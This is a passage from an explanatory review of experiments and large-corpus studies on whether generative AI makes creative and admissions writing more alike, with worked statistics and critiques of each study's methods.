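*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes one such experiment, in which 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Each writer received one of three topics at random: an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these writers, 95 worked alone, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence story summary that the writers could not copy and paste. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% did.

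Another 600 people rated the stories on scales from 1 to 9, at first without knowing which writers had received help. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. Compared with the stories of people who wrote alone, the stories of people who received help scored as follows.

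| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +0.21 points (5.4%) | +0.31 points (8.1%) |
| Usefulness rating | +0.19 points (3.7%) | +0.45 points (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points (10.7%) | +0.72 points (8.9%) |

The gains in ratings went mainly to people who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, a test in which everyone named ten unrelated nouns before writing. When low scorers could get up to five ideas, their stories were rated about as highly as those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing from the help. Access to up to five ideas raised average ratings more than access to one, without making the stories any more alike.

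### A percentage of a range

The percentages in the table have different bases. Those for the ratings are relative to the average for people who wrote alone, so an 8.1% gain in novelty is about a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

Doshi and Hauser measured each story's cosine similarity to the average embedding of all the other stories in its group and multiplied it by 100. Among people who wrote alone, the highest and lowest scores were 8.10 points apart. The rise of 0.87 points is 10.7% of that range. This percentage does not mean that the stories became 10.7% more similar or that 10.7% of them shared a plot. On the ordinary cosine scale, the rise is 0.0087, which corresponds to a rise of at most about 0.017 in mean pairwise similarity.

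The range is an awkward basis for comparison because it depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. A single very strange story could have doubled it and halved the percentage. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the scores, would be more stable. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the range of 95 of them is about five standard deviations. The two increases would then be about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

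The evidence for the rise is also somewhat weaker than its p-values suggest (below 0.001 for one idea and 0.003 for up to five). The calculation treats the stories' scores as independent, but each story is also part of the average that the others are compared with. Jo and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that standard tests understate the uncertainty of scores like these.

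Doshi and Hauser report another percentage that is easy to confuse with these. Stories by people who could get one idea were 5.2% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than stories by people who wrote alone, whose average similarity was 82.85. For people who had seen no idea, the researchers picked one at random from those GPT-4 had supplied on the same topic. The 5.2% therefore shows that writers built on the idea they had seen. This would make different writers' stories converge only if GPT-4's ideas also resembled each other, which they probably did, because the button sent the same one-sentence request for everyone with the same topic.

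### Whether writers face a social dilemma

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. A writer whose AI-assisted stories get better ratings has a reason to keep using AI. If most writers do the same, stories become less varied overall, and publishers who embrace AI-assisted stories will end up with similar books.

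The experiment supports two parts of this argument, since AI help raised both the stories' ratings and their similarity. But in a dilemma, writers would still gain from AI after most others had adopted it, and the experiment didn't test that. Each rater read only six stories, drawn from all three groups. Someone who had read hundreds of AI-assisted sea adventures might find the next one less novel, and the advantage of using AI would then shrink as more people used it. Writers would also have to notice the advantage, but those with access to AI rated their own stories no higher for novelty or usefulness than the others did. The loss to the group is also an assumption, because nobody asked readers whether they would prefer a more varied collection of slightly weaker stories.

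The result is much harder to extend to a whole culture. Everyone wrote on one of three topics, with ideas from one model given a fixed request. Outside the experiment, people choose their own subjects and describe them in their own words, so the suggestions they get should differ more. Doshi and Hauser expect that freer use of the model would benefit writers more, but it could also make their stories less similar.

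Writers' stories could also become more alike outside the experiment than they did in it. The variety of models on the market offers little protection, since Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies gave answers nearly as alike as models from the same company. Writers also read and imitate each other, so sameness could build up over years, which a single session can't measure. The experiment is good evidence that a shared source of ideas makes stories on a shared topic more alike, but it provides very little evidence about how far fiction in general would narrow.

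### Essays with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The similarity might come from any model's help or from something specific to modern assistants. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) separated these explanations by comparing GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

The researchers hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, each on a different question. Pressing the Tab key brought up five continuations of the text. The writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. They accepted one about 70% of the time with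 both models. GPT-3 contributed 36% of the characters in its essays and InstructGPT 32%.

To compare the essays' arguments, the researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They measured the similarity of the lists with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many distinct ones remained.

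| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Different five-word runs, share of all such runs | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. Under the loosest of four definitions, the share was 54% even for people who wrote alone, but people who wrote with InstructGPT had the lowest share under every definition.

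Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. Both models supplied about a third of the text, so having a model's help does not by itself explain the difference. Padmakumar and He traced it mainly to the passages InstructGPT contributed, which were less varied. The passages people wrote themselves did not become less varied. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers to a single prompt.

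Essays written with GPT-3 scored slightly worse than the unaided ones on all three measures in the table, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-3's help had no effect. The result also has limited practical use, because almost everyone who writes with AI today uses a post-trained assistant.

### One person's range and the group's

Each person in Doshi and Hauser's experiment wrote only one story, so we can't tell how the similarity arose. GPT-4 might have narrowed each writer's range of ideas, so that a second story by the same person would have resembled the first. Or each writer's range might have stayed as wide as before but overlapped more with other writers' ranges.

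Anderson and colleagues could separate these possibilities because each person in their comparison of ChatGPT with the Oblique Strategies cards listed many ideas. The tasks were to improve a toy or a jigsaw puzzle and to imagine the consequences of an impossible event, such as gravity becoming very weak. People had eight minutes per task and listed about eight ideas. The researchers measured each idea's distance from the average of the same person's ideas for that task and from the average of everyone's.

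| Average distance | Cards | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| From the person's own average | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| From the whole group's average | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Only the group's distance fell clearly, by 0.47 standard deviations. If ChatGPT had made individuals fixate on a narrow set of ideas, the distance in the first row would have fallen clearly too. The result resembles the invented case in which ten users all receive the same haunted lighthouse and stolen violin. The sizes of the distances can't be compared between rows, because a group's average combines far more ideas than one person's.

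Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar suggestions to different people. That is plausible, since 31 of the 36 participants pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word. People could see their own lists and avoid repeating themselves, but they couldn't see that strangers were writing down the same ideas.

The design can distinguish between each person's ideas becoming less varied and different people's ideas becoming more alike, but the sample was too small to rule out that both happened. The confidence interval for the change in variety within each person's ideas runs from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.01, so ChatGPT may have narrowed people's own ideas a little.

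The researchers also suggest why the cards did less than ChatGPT to make ideas alike, even though everyone drew from the same deck. A user who draws a card that reads "Turn it upside down" still has to turn that into an idea for a better toy, and different people do so differently. ChatGPT usually offers an idea that already looks finished. People took 64% of the credit for their ideas when they used the cards and 48% when they used ChatGPT.

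### What d = 0.334 means

The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer combines 61 measured effects from 19 experiments and other studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an average effect size of d = 0.334, which means similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI.

Suppose every work has a score for how similar it is to the other works in its group, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. An AI-assisted work picked at random would score higher than a randomly picked unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The average AI-assisted work would score higher than about 63% of unaided works. This difference is too small to detect by reading a few stories.

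The average effect remained significant in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias (journals' tendency to favor positive results) doesn't explain it. The effect was stronger in tasks that limit what an idea can be about than in open tests of divergent thinking. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found some indication that the sameness persists after people stop using AI and that it appears outside experiments.

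An average over such different studies does not predict the effect of any one tool. Padmakumar and He found a clear effect with one model and no detectable effect with another, although the writers and topics were the same. The size of the effect also depends on which groups are compared. Wenger and Kenett's effect sizes of 1.4 to 2.2 are several times larger, but they measure the difference between models and people rather than between people who use AI and people who don't.

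An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss. It reviewed 28 studies and reported an effect of g = −0.86 on the diversity of ideas that people produced with AI. (Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, and it is negative here because it measures diversity instead of similarity.) In the picture above, that effect would raise the 59% to about 73%. The review also found that people who worked with AI were more creative than those who worked alone (g = 0.27), much as Doshi and Hauser did.

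The two reviews agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than two. One possible reason is that the studies divide by different standard deviations. Group averages vary less than individual works, so the same change in similarity gives a larger effect when a study divides by the spread among groups. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from a review that used a statistical model allowing for several effects from one study and that focused on homogenization, while the review by Holzner and colleagues also covered several other questions.

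*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* describes the effect as subtle in any one case but consequential when many people use similar systems. More users do mean more affected works, but a pool's average similarity doesn't rise just because the pool gets bigger. It depends on the share of writers who use AI and on how they use it. Several experiments in 2026 varied these factors directly.

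### Rewarding originality

People in an online experiment may accept a model's text because they want to finish. Jo and Raghavan tested whether a reason to stand out would change that. In one study, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each study, half wrote alone and half had to use GPT-5 mini at least once, in a chat window next to their text.

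The researchers also told half of each group that the most original submissions would earn a bonus, and told the other half that everyone who met a standard of technical quality would earn one. They measured similarity with seven embedding models and with word-based measures. The following figures come from one of the embedding models. Each is the mean pairwise similarity of the AI-assisted texts minus that of the unaided texts.

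| | Stories, quality bonus | Stories, originality bonus | Pitches, quality bonus | Pitches, originality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's first full draft | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Final text | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.030 |

Most people asked for a complete draft at some point (91% in the story study and 83% in the pitch study), and these drafts were very similar. People then removed much of this similarity. Under the quality bonus, about a third of the drafts' excess similarity remained in the stories and about two thirds in the pitches.

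The originality bonus made a clear difference only for the pitches, where it offset 74% of the effect of AI (95% confidence interval about 39% to 109%). AI-assisted pitches were significantly more varied with the bonus when measured with six of the seven embedding models. In the story study, which had half as many people, the differences were mostly in the same direction but could be due to chance.

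According to three of the seven embedding models, pitches written with AI for an originality bonus were not significantly more alike, at the 5% level, than unaided pitches with the same bonus. The bonus offset 66% to 79% of AI's effect on similarity when measured with four general-purpose embedding models, compared with 8% and 28% when measured with two models designed to capture style. The style estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that people changed the content of their pitches more than the style.

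People competed for a limited number of originality bonuses, whereas anyone could earn the quality bonus, so competition itself may have made people try harder to be different. The stories also had an advantage over everyday chatbot use because everyone spent up to five minutes planning without AI before writing.

In the pitch study, people were more original under the originality bonus even though they used the model about as much as under the quality bonus. They kept less of its text. In the typical pitch, 67% of the three-word runs came from the model, compared with 87% under the quality bonus. In the story study, people who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. This doesn't prove that keeping less text causes more variety, because people chose how much to keep. People with more experience of writing with AI tended to keep more, so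 familiarity with the tools may not solve the problem.

### Planning, writing, reviewing or revising

When a model does most of the work on a story, a person's influence may depend on the stage at which they contribute. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the telephone game. One participant planned a story and passed the plan to another, who wrote a draft. Others then reviewed and revised it twice. People filled every role in some chains, and GPT-4 Turbo filled every role in others. In the rest, people filled one of the four roles and the model filled the other three. The chains used four prompts from r/WritingPrompts.

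Diversity here is 1 minus a story's average similarity to stories from other chains with the same prompt. It averaged 0.53 in the all-human chains and 0.19 in the all-AI chains. When people took a single role, the final stories had the following diversity.

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revised | 0.401 |
| Planned | 0.358 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewed | 0.214 |

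Reviewers added almost no measurable diversity, because the model could ignore their advice. People who wrote the draft added a lot at first, but the model's revisions removed some of it. Stories with human plans lost less diversity between the draft and the final version (0.04) than stories with human drafts (0.076). Revisers made the last changes to each story, so the model could not undo them. They also contributed twice per chain, while planners contributed once, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to planning.

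Li, Hu and colleagues recommend having people plan because they think human revision reduces creativity. Raters gave the stories that people revised an average of 4.54 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 5.10 for all-AI stories. But this difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and each condition had only about 24 chains, so the evidence that revision is better or worse than planning is weak. The evidence that one human role is not enough is much stronger, since all four conditions ended well below the all-human chains.

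### When people write from a model's short ideas

Some ways of working with AI produce answers as varied as those people write without it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of working on two kinds of tasks. In one, people proposed creative hypotheses, for example about why the stars are disappearing one by one. In the other, they wrote stories of three to five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". For each task and way of working, the researchers collected about 50 answers and computed the average distance between them, using a measure that closely matched how people sorted the answers into groups.

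Variety fell most when the researchers assumed that users would copy the model's answer unchanged. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or when the model finished a person's draft. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the text, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people who worked alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied.

A smaller study of the hypothesis tasks gives exact figures. It compared GPT-5.4 with a mix of ten other models instructed to answer as different characters. In the table, 1 is the diversity of answers by people working alone.

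| | One model | Mix of models and characters |
|---|---|---|
| Users copy the model's answer | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Users write from the model's ideas | 0.98 | 1.05 |

Each figure is based on 20 answers to each of two tasks, so the 0.05 lead over the human-only level could easily be chance. The gap between 0.33 and 0.98 is too large to dismiss as chance. The model was the same in both cases, and almost all the lost variety returned when people wrote their own answers from its ideas.

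This seems to conflict with Doshi and Hauser's result, since their writers also received only ideas. But GPT-4 gave those writers a complete plot in three sentences, while the model in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gave several phrases of three to five words. A short phrase leaves more for the writer to work out, as the Oblique Strategies cards do. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by comparing short and finished ideas from the same model on the same task.

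### Several models or several characters

Using several models might make writers' work less similar than if everyone consulted the same one. Nguyen and colleagues used such a mixture, but they also had the models play characters, such as a crime novel enthusiast in Washington. Their main experiment let them separate the two changes by first comparing the original model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with the same model playing characters, and then adding four other models that also played characters.

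When users copied the answers, the characters alone raised diversity by 0.24 for hypotheses and 0.31 for stories, again with the human-only level as 1. Adding the other models raised it by a further 0.20 and 0.15. More than half of the gain came from giving a single model different instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that switching companies adds little variety. Developers could therefore increase diversity by varying a model's instructions between users, without needing their competitors' models.

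The gains in diversity were much smaller when people did more of the work. For people who wrote from the model's ideas, the whole change raised diversity by 0.08 in stories and lowered it by 0.02 in hypotheses. A mixture of models can add little diversity when writers are already producing varied texts.

### When only some people use AI

In most experiments, everyone in the AI group has access to AI. In a real population, some people use it and others don't. If a share x of people use AI, the average distance between two works in the whole population is

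D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

Here D_H is the average distance between two unaided works, D_A is the average distance between two AI-assisted works, and D_HA is the average distance between one of each. Each weight is the chance that a random pair of works is of that kind.

Suppose that D_H is 1 and D_A is 0.8, so AI-assisted works are more alike than unaided ones. If D_HA is also 1, diversity falls to 0.95 when half of the people use AI and to 0.8 when all of them do. But AI-assisted works may differ systematically from unaided ones. If D_HA is 1.1, diversity first rises, reaching 1.025 when a quarter of the people use AI, then returns to 1 when half do and falls to 0.8 when everyone does. Nguyen and colleagues found several curves with a peak in the middle like this one when they used the mix of models. A study that compares only full use with no use would miss the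 peak.

The formula also shows that average distance can mislead, because a monotonous group of AI-assisted works can raise the total simply by being unlike the human ones. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4 on the hypothesis tasks. Half of those offered a finished answer to copy accepted it. The diversity of the whole group fell by only 16%, although GPT-5.4's answers are about a third as varied as people's. A reader of all the answers would notice much more repetition than that figure suggests.

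The same experiment also measured quality and time, and people gained less from getting ideas than from copying. When people could copy, the average quality of the answers was 24% higher than without AI, and they spent 40% less time. When they could get ideas, two thirds accepted, and the group's answers were 5% more diverse than without AI, but average quality was 5% lower and people spent only 12% less time.

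## Large collections: admissions essays and texts before and after ChatGPT

Experiments with writers usually involve a few hundred people and a handful of topics. University applications and websites contain hundreds of thousands of texts, enough to study how variety changes as a collection grows and whether variety fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The drawback is that the writers weren't randomly assigned to write with or without AI.

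### What the fifth essay adds

One way to measure a growing collection, without averaging over pairs of texts, is to read the texts in order and count the ideas in each that no earlier text contained. Suppose there are two sets of five admissions essays, with three ideas per essay. In set A, the first essay is about a grandmother's recipes, a move to a new town and a chemistry lab. The second repeats the lab and adds a stutter and a debate club, and each later essay also repeats one idea and adds two. In set B, the first essay is about a failed experiment, a mentor and resilience. The second adds a community garden, the third adds a robotics team, and the last two only recombine these ideas.

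| Essay | New ideas, set A | Total, set A | New ideas, set B | Total, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 5 |

Individual essays in the two sets look equally rich in ideas, but the gap between the sets' running totals grows from one idea at the second essay to six at the fifth. How much each essay adds to the total depends on the reading order, so a fair curve averages over many random orders. The running total also distinguishes van Dam's two sets of three stories, which pairwise measures could not do.

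A small difference in how many new ideas each essay adds can become a large one across a collection. Suppose that n essays by people contain 3 × n^0.8 distinct ideas, and n essays by a model contain 3 × n^0.6. The second essay then adds 2.2 new ideas if people wrote the essays and 1.5 if the model did, a difference a reader would hardly notice. After 1,000 essays the totals are about 754 and 189, and after 50,000 they are about 17,200 and 2,000. But if the model produces each idea that people have at least occasionally, its total will eventually catch up.

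### 2,200 essays by applicants and GPT-4

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) measured the diversity growth rate, which is how much each additional essay increases a collection's diversity. Their three preregistered studies compared 2,200 admissions essays, some written by people and others by GPT-4. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the difference grew as more essays were included. According to *AI essays less diverse than student writing* (Apeejay News), the applicants wrote their essays between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and these essays added two to eight times as much diversity as GPT-4's.

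*Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (Moon, Kronthal and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the analysis, uses a computed score instead of having a person count ideas. The score, divergent semantic integration (DSI), is the average distance in meaning between the words of a text. The researchers drew random pools of 2 to 34 essays, scored each pool as a whole, and calculated how far its score exceeded that of the average single essay. The gains below come from the curves they fitted, and all scores are multiplied by 1,000.

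| | Applicants | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a single essay | 829.9 | 826.9 |
| Standard deviation of single essays | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Gain in a pool of 2 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain in a pool of 34 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

Single essays by people and by GPT-4 scored almost the same, but pooling essays raised the score several times as much for people as for GPT-4. The increase was slightly larger still for a second sample of applicants, drawn about equally from six racial and ethnic groups.

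These gains are not counts of ideas, however, and an average behaves differently from a count. Let W be the average distance between two words in the same essay and B the average distance between words in different essays. If the essays are equally long, a share of about 1/n of the word pairs in a pool of n essays comes from within one essay, so

gain(n) ≈ (1 − 1/n) × (B − W)

Half of the eventual gain comes with the second essay, and 97% by the 34th. The gap between people and GPT-4 grows by the same factor, even if GPT-4 becomes no more repetitive in larger collections. This version is therefore a pairwise average again, taken between words instead of essays. The higher gain for people is good evidence that their essays differ more, but the widening of the gap adds little to that evidence. The same would apply to the larger study if it scored its pools this way.

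Moon, Green and Kushlev also changed GPT-4's prompts and parameters, but the difference persisted. Apeejay News reports that these changes included asking for creativity and step-by-step reasoning, and that they made individual essays more original. The persistent difference is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording a request made pooled metaphors more varied, because rewording can reduce a difference without eliminating it.

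A more serious limitation is that applicants write about their own lives, while GPT-4 was given only the question. The comparison shows how similar essays would be if applicants had a model write them without telling it anything about themselves. Most would give it some details, which would make the essays differ more.

Parents, teachers and professional counselors may also shape the human essays, as *The topography of thought* points out. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) adds that affluent families buy much of the specialized coaching. If coaches steer their clients toward the same few themes, the human baseline is less varied than unaided writing would be, and the study understates the difference.

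### 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT

In a follow-up by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era* compared personal statements submitted by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the words in the essays became more diverse, but the sentences within an essay became more similar in meaning, as did different applicants' essays. Measuring vocabulary alone would have missed this convergence in meaning.

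Besides AI, a change in admissions law could have contributed. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but let universities consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. By August, Fortune (2023) was discussing how well ChatGPT could write about race in an admissions essay. If the ruling led more applicants to write about their identity, their essays could have become more alike in theme even without AI. The effect would probably be largest among minority applicants, and *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the follow-up, found particularly large shifts among racial and linguistic minorities.

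The ruling does not readily explain the richer vocabulary, though. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues also found the same pattern in three controlled experiments. In some of them, according to the newspaper To Vima, students uploaded essays from before 2022 and had AI revise or replace them. Revised essays stayed more distinct than newly generated ones. The experiments are good evidence that AI can cause this combination of changes, but they can't show how much of the change among real applicants was caused by AI.

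### How much authors differ in style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied style instead of ideas. Their paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. It scores each text on five features of complexity. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of words that are different and the number that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. If cᵢ is the score of text i and c̄ is the average over N texts,

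variance = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²

Suppose the share of distinct words in three authors' texts is 40%, 50% and 60%. If a model edits all three texts to 50%, the variance falls to zero but the average stays the same. The calculation doesn't depend on what the texts are about, so three versions of one story can have a higher variance than three unrelated stories. Low variance in these features therefore shows that authors write with similar complexity, but not whether they have similar ideas.

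To test how language models affect style, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 1,000 abstracts of computer science preprints, all written before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all now several generations old, rephrase the texts or correct their grammar and syntax. According to the paper's summary, rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%.

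| | Stories, rephrased | Stories, corrected | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −31% | −25% | −22% | −21% |
| Llama 3 70B | −51% | −24% | −29% | +23% |
| Gemini Pro | −16% | −24% | −21% | −18% |

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant decreases. Of the other two, the decrease of 16% could be due to chance, and Llama's corrections made the abstracts more varied. In other texts, the variance fell sharply for speeches from the US Congress, stayed the same when GPT-3.5 rephrased or corrected students' essays, and rose by 12% to 15% for Facebook posts when the request was for readability, naturalness or plain language. Rewriting usually makes complexity more uniform, but the paper's claim that the effect holds across all its prompts is too strong.

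The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning. The cosine similarity between original and rewrite exceeded 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers rated the similarity of 20 pairs of stories at 2.97 out of 3 on average. But keeping the information is a modest standard for fiction. In one example, a captive strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side, which becomes "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" in the academic version.

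Programs trained on the original texts were also worse at predicting authors' traits, such as age, gender and personality, from the rewrites. Their scores fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program trained on one kind of text will usually do worse on another, so this drop alone doesn't show that the authors' writing became more alike. But the errors also leaned toward predicting that authors were older, male and Democratic, which suggests that rewriting changed the typical style as well as narrowing the range. *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a separate comparison that found a similar lean in admissions essays GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from scratch.

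A newer model had more uneven effects, which a single figure for homogenization would hide. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions and used GPT-5 to score their structure. Variance in how the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, but variance in how many perspectives they considered rose. Variety in depth of argument fell under less specific instructions and rose under more specific ones.

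### Stories, local news and abstracts from 2018 to 2024

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the variance in complexity month by month in three collections: 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, 80,238 computer science abstracts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. The Patch data ends in November 2023 and the rest a year later. The statistical model was

variance = a + b × time + c × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + d × time since the launch

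Here b is the trend before ChatGPT's release, c is any sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterward.

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Trend after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Falling |
| Abstracts | Falling | No clear jump | Falling faster |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling (p = 0.049 for the change) |

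In all three collections, authors' styles became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Like the paper, Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes an immediate shock as well, but one appears only in the local news. AI use doesn't explain a sudden drop well, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. A change at Patch seems at least as likely an explanation.

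To connect the decline with AI, the researchers had to infer from the texts who had used it. Their detector, Binoculars, flags writing that is unusually predictable to a language model. On benchmarks it catches over 95% of AI-written text and wrongly flags under 1% of human text. Its accuracy is unknown on texts that people and models wrote together, which is how many people use AI.

They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether knowing the share of flagged texts in past months helps forecast the variance better than past variance alone. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the stories (p = 0.002) but not for the local news (p = 0.114). The researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles, although they had chosen Patch partly because its writers face less regulation than those at larger outlets.

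A significant Granger test means that one series helps to predict another, which can happen when a third factor drives both. In addition, ChatGPT did not exist for 59 of the 83 months of stories and abstracts, so most of the texts flagged in those months were probably false alarms. For the stories, the test used the previous 20 months of both series, which required estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The researchers interpret the 20 months as a sign that Reddit users adopted AI slowly, but the test uses all 20 months together, so it doesn't identify a delay.

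The detector scores and the outcome are also calculated from the same texts, and both depend on how predictable the words are. Sourati and colleagues reply that the detector measures the level of predictability, while the outcome measures the variance in complexity. This answers only part of the objection, because a change in the kind of text people post could alter both. More researchers entering a field, new moderators on a forum or a change in typical length could have that effect. The study was not preregistered, and it has no comparison group of people who wrote during the same months without access to a chatbot.

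Like average distance, the variance of a whole collection depends on the share x of texts that are AI-assisted:

V = (1 − x) × V_H + x × V_A + x(1 − x) × (m_A − m_H)²

where V_H and V_A are the variances of the unaided and AI-assisted texts, and m_H and m_A are their averages. Suppose that V_H is 1, V_A is 0.75 and a fifth of the texts are AI-assisted. The variance then falls by 5% if the averages are equal, but by only 1% if they differ by half a standard deviation. The averages probably do differ, since the complexity scores rose after ChatGPT's release. A large fall in variance at a time when few people used AI would therefore need a further explanation. Sourati and colleagues suggest one, that people who don't use AI may imitate the AI-assisted writing they read, but their data can't distinguish imitation from undetected use.

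## How much of the range of human writing models reach

By measures of spread, a model's stories could be as varied as human fiction and still be stories that hardly any person would write.

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, found something similar with opening chapters by GPT-5. Some prompts contained only a request for the first chapter of a literary novel. Others included detailed instructions and one of 233 invented author biographies, each loosely modeled on a real novelist. The human texts were 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes.

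| | Average similarity within the set | Average similarity to the prize novels |
|---|---|---|
| Prize novels | 0.635 | |
| Chapters, short request | 0.682 | 0.525 |
| Chapters, detailed request with a biography | 0.580 | 0.541 |

Judged by spread alone, the chapters written with biographies are more varied than the novels. But a chapter and a novel are less alike than two novels or two of these chapters, so the two sets lie in partly different places. The averages also show how far apart the sets' centers are:

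squared distance between centers = s_H + s_A − 2 × s_HA

Here s_H and s_A are the average similarities within the human and AI sets, and s_HA is the average similarity between the two sets. The detailed request halved the squared distance, from 0.267 with the short request to 0.133, although similarity to the novels rose by only 0.016.

The AI chapters may not be more varied than the novels. Wilkens represented each novel by the average of its parts but each AI text by a single chapter. Averaging removes much of what is distinctive about each part, which makes the novels look more alike. The comparison between the two kinds of request doesn't have this problem, because both produced single chapters.

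### MAUVE, precision and recall

Researchers had earlier tried to measure the whole difference between human and generated text with one number. The best-known such measure is MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which covers two kinds of error. A model may write texts that people would not, or fail to write texts that people would.

To compute it, one embeds both sets of texts, sorts all of them into clusters (500 by default), and records what share of each set falls into each cluster. Let P be the human shares and Q the model's. The usual measure of how badly one set of shares fits another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

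KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(j) ln [Q(j) / P(j)], summed over all clusters j

This is infinite if the model uses even one cluster that people never use. MAUVE therefore compares both P and Q with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

(e^(−c × KL(Q‖R)), e^(−c × KL(P‖R)))

where c is a constant, usually 5. The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if the shares are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. In tests with GPT-2, text made by always choosing the likeliest next word scored 0.02, and ordinary random sampling scored 0.88. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which texts seemed most human.

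A single score can't distinguish a set of texts that is too narrow from one that is partly off target. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) show this with news articles in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. Their reference set contains articles about world news and sport. One test set contains only world news, so it is too narrow. Another is divided equally among world news, sport, business and science, so half of it is off target. The two sets get almost the same MAUVE score.

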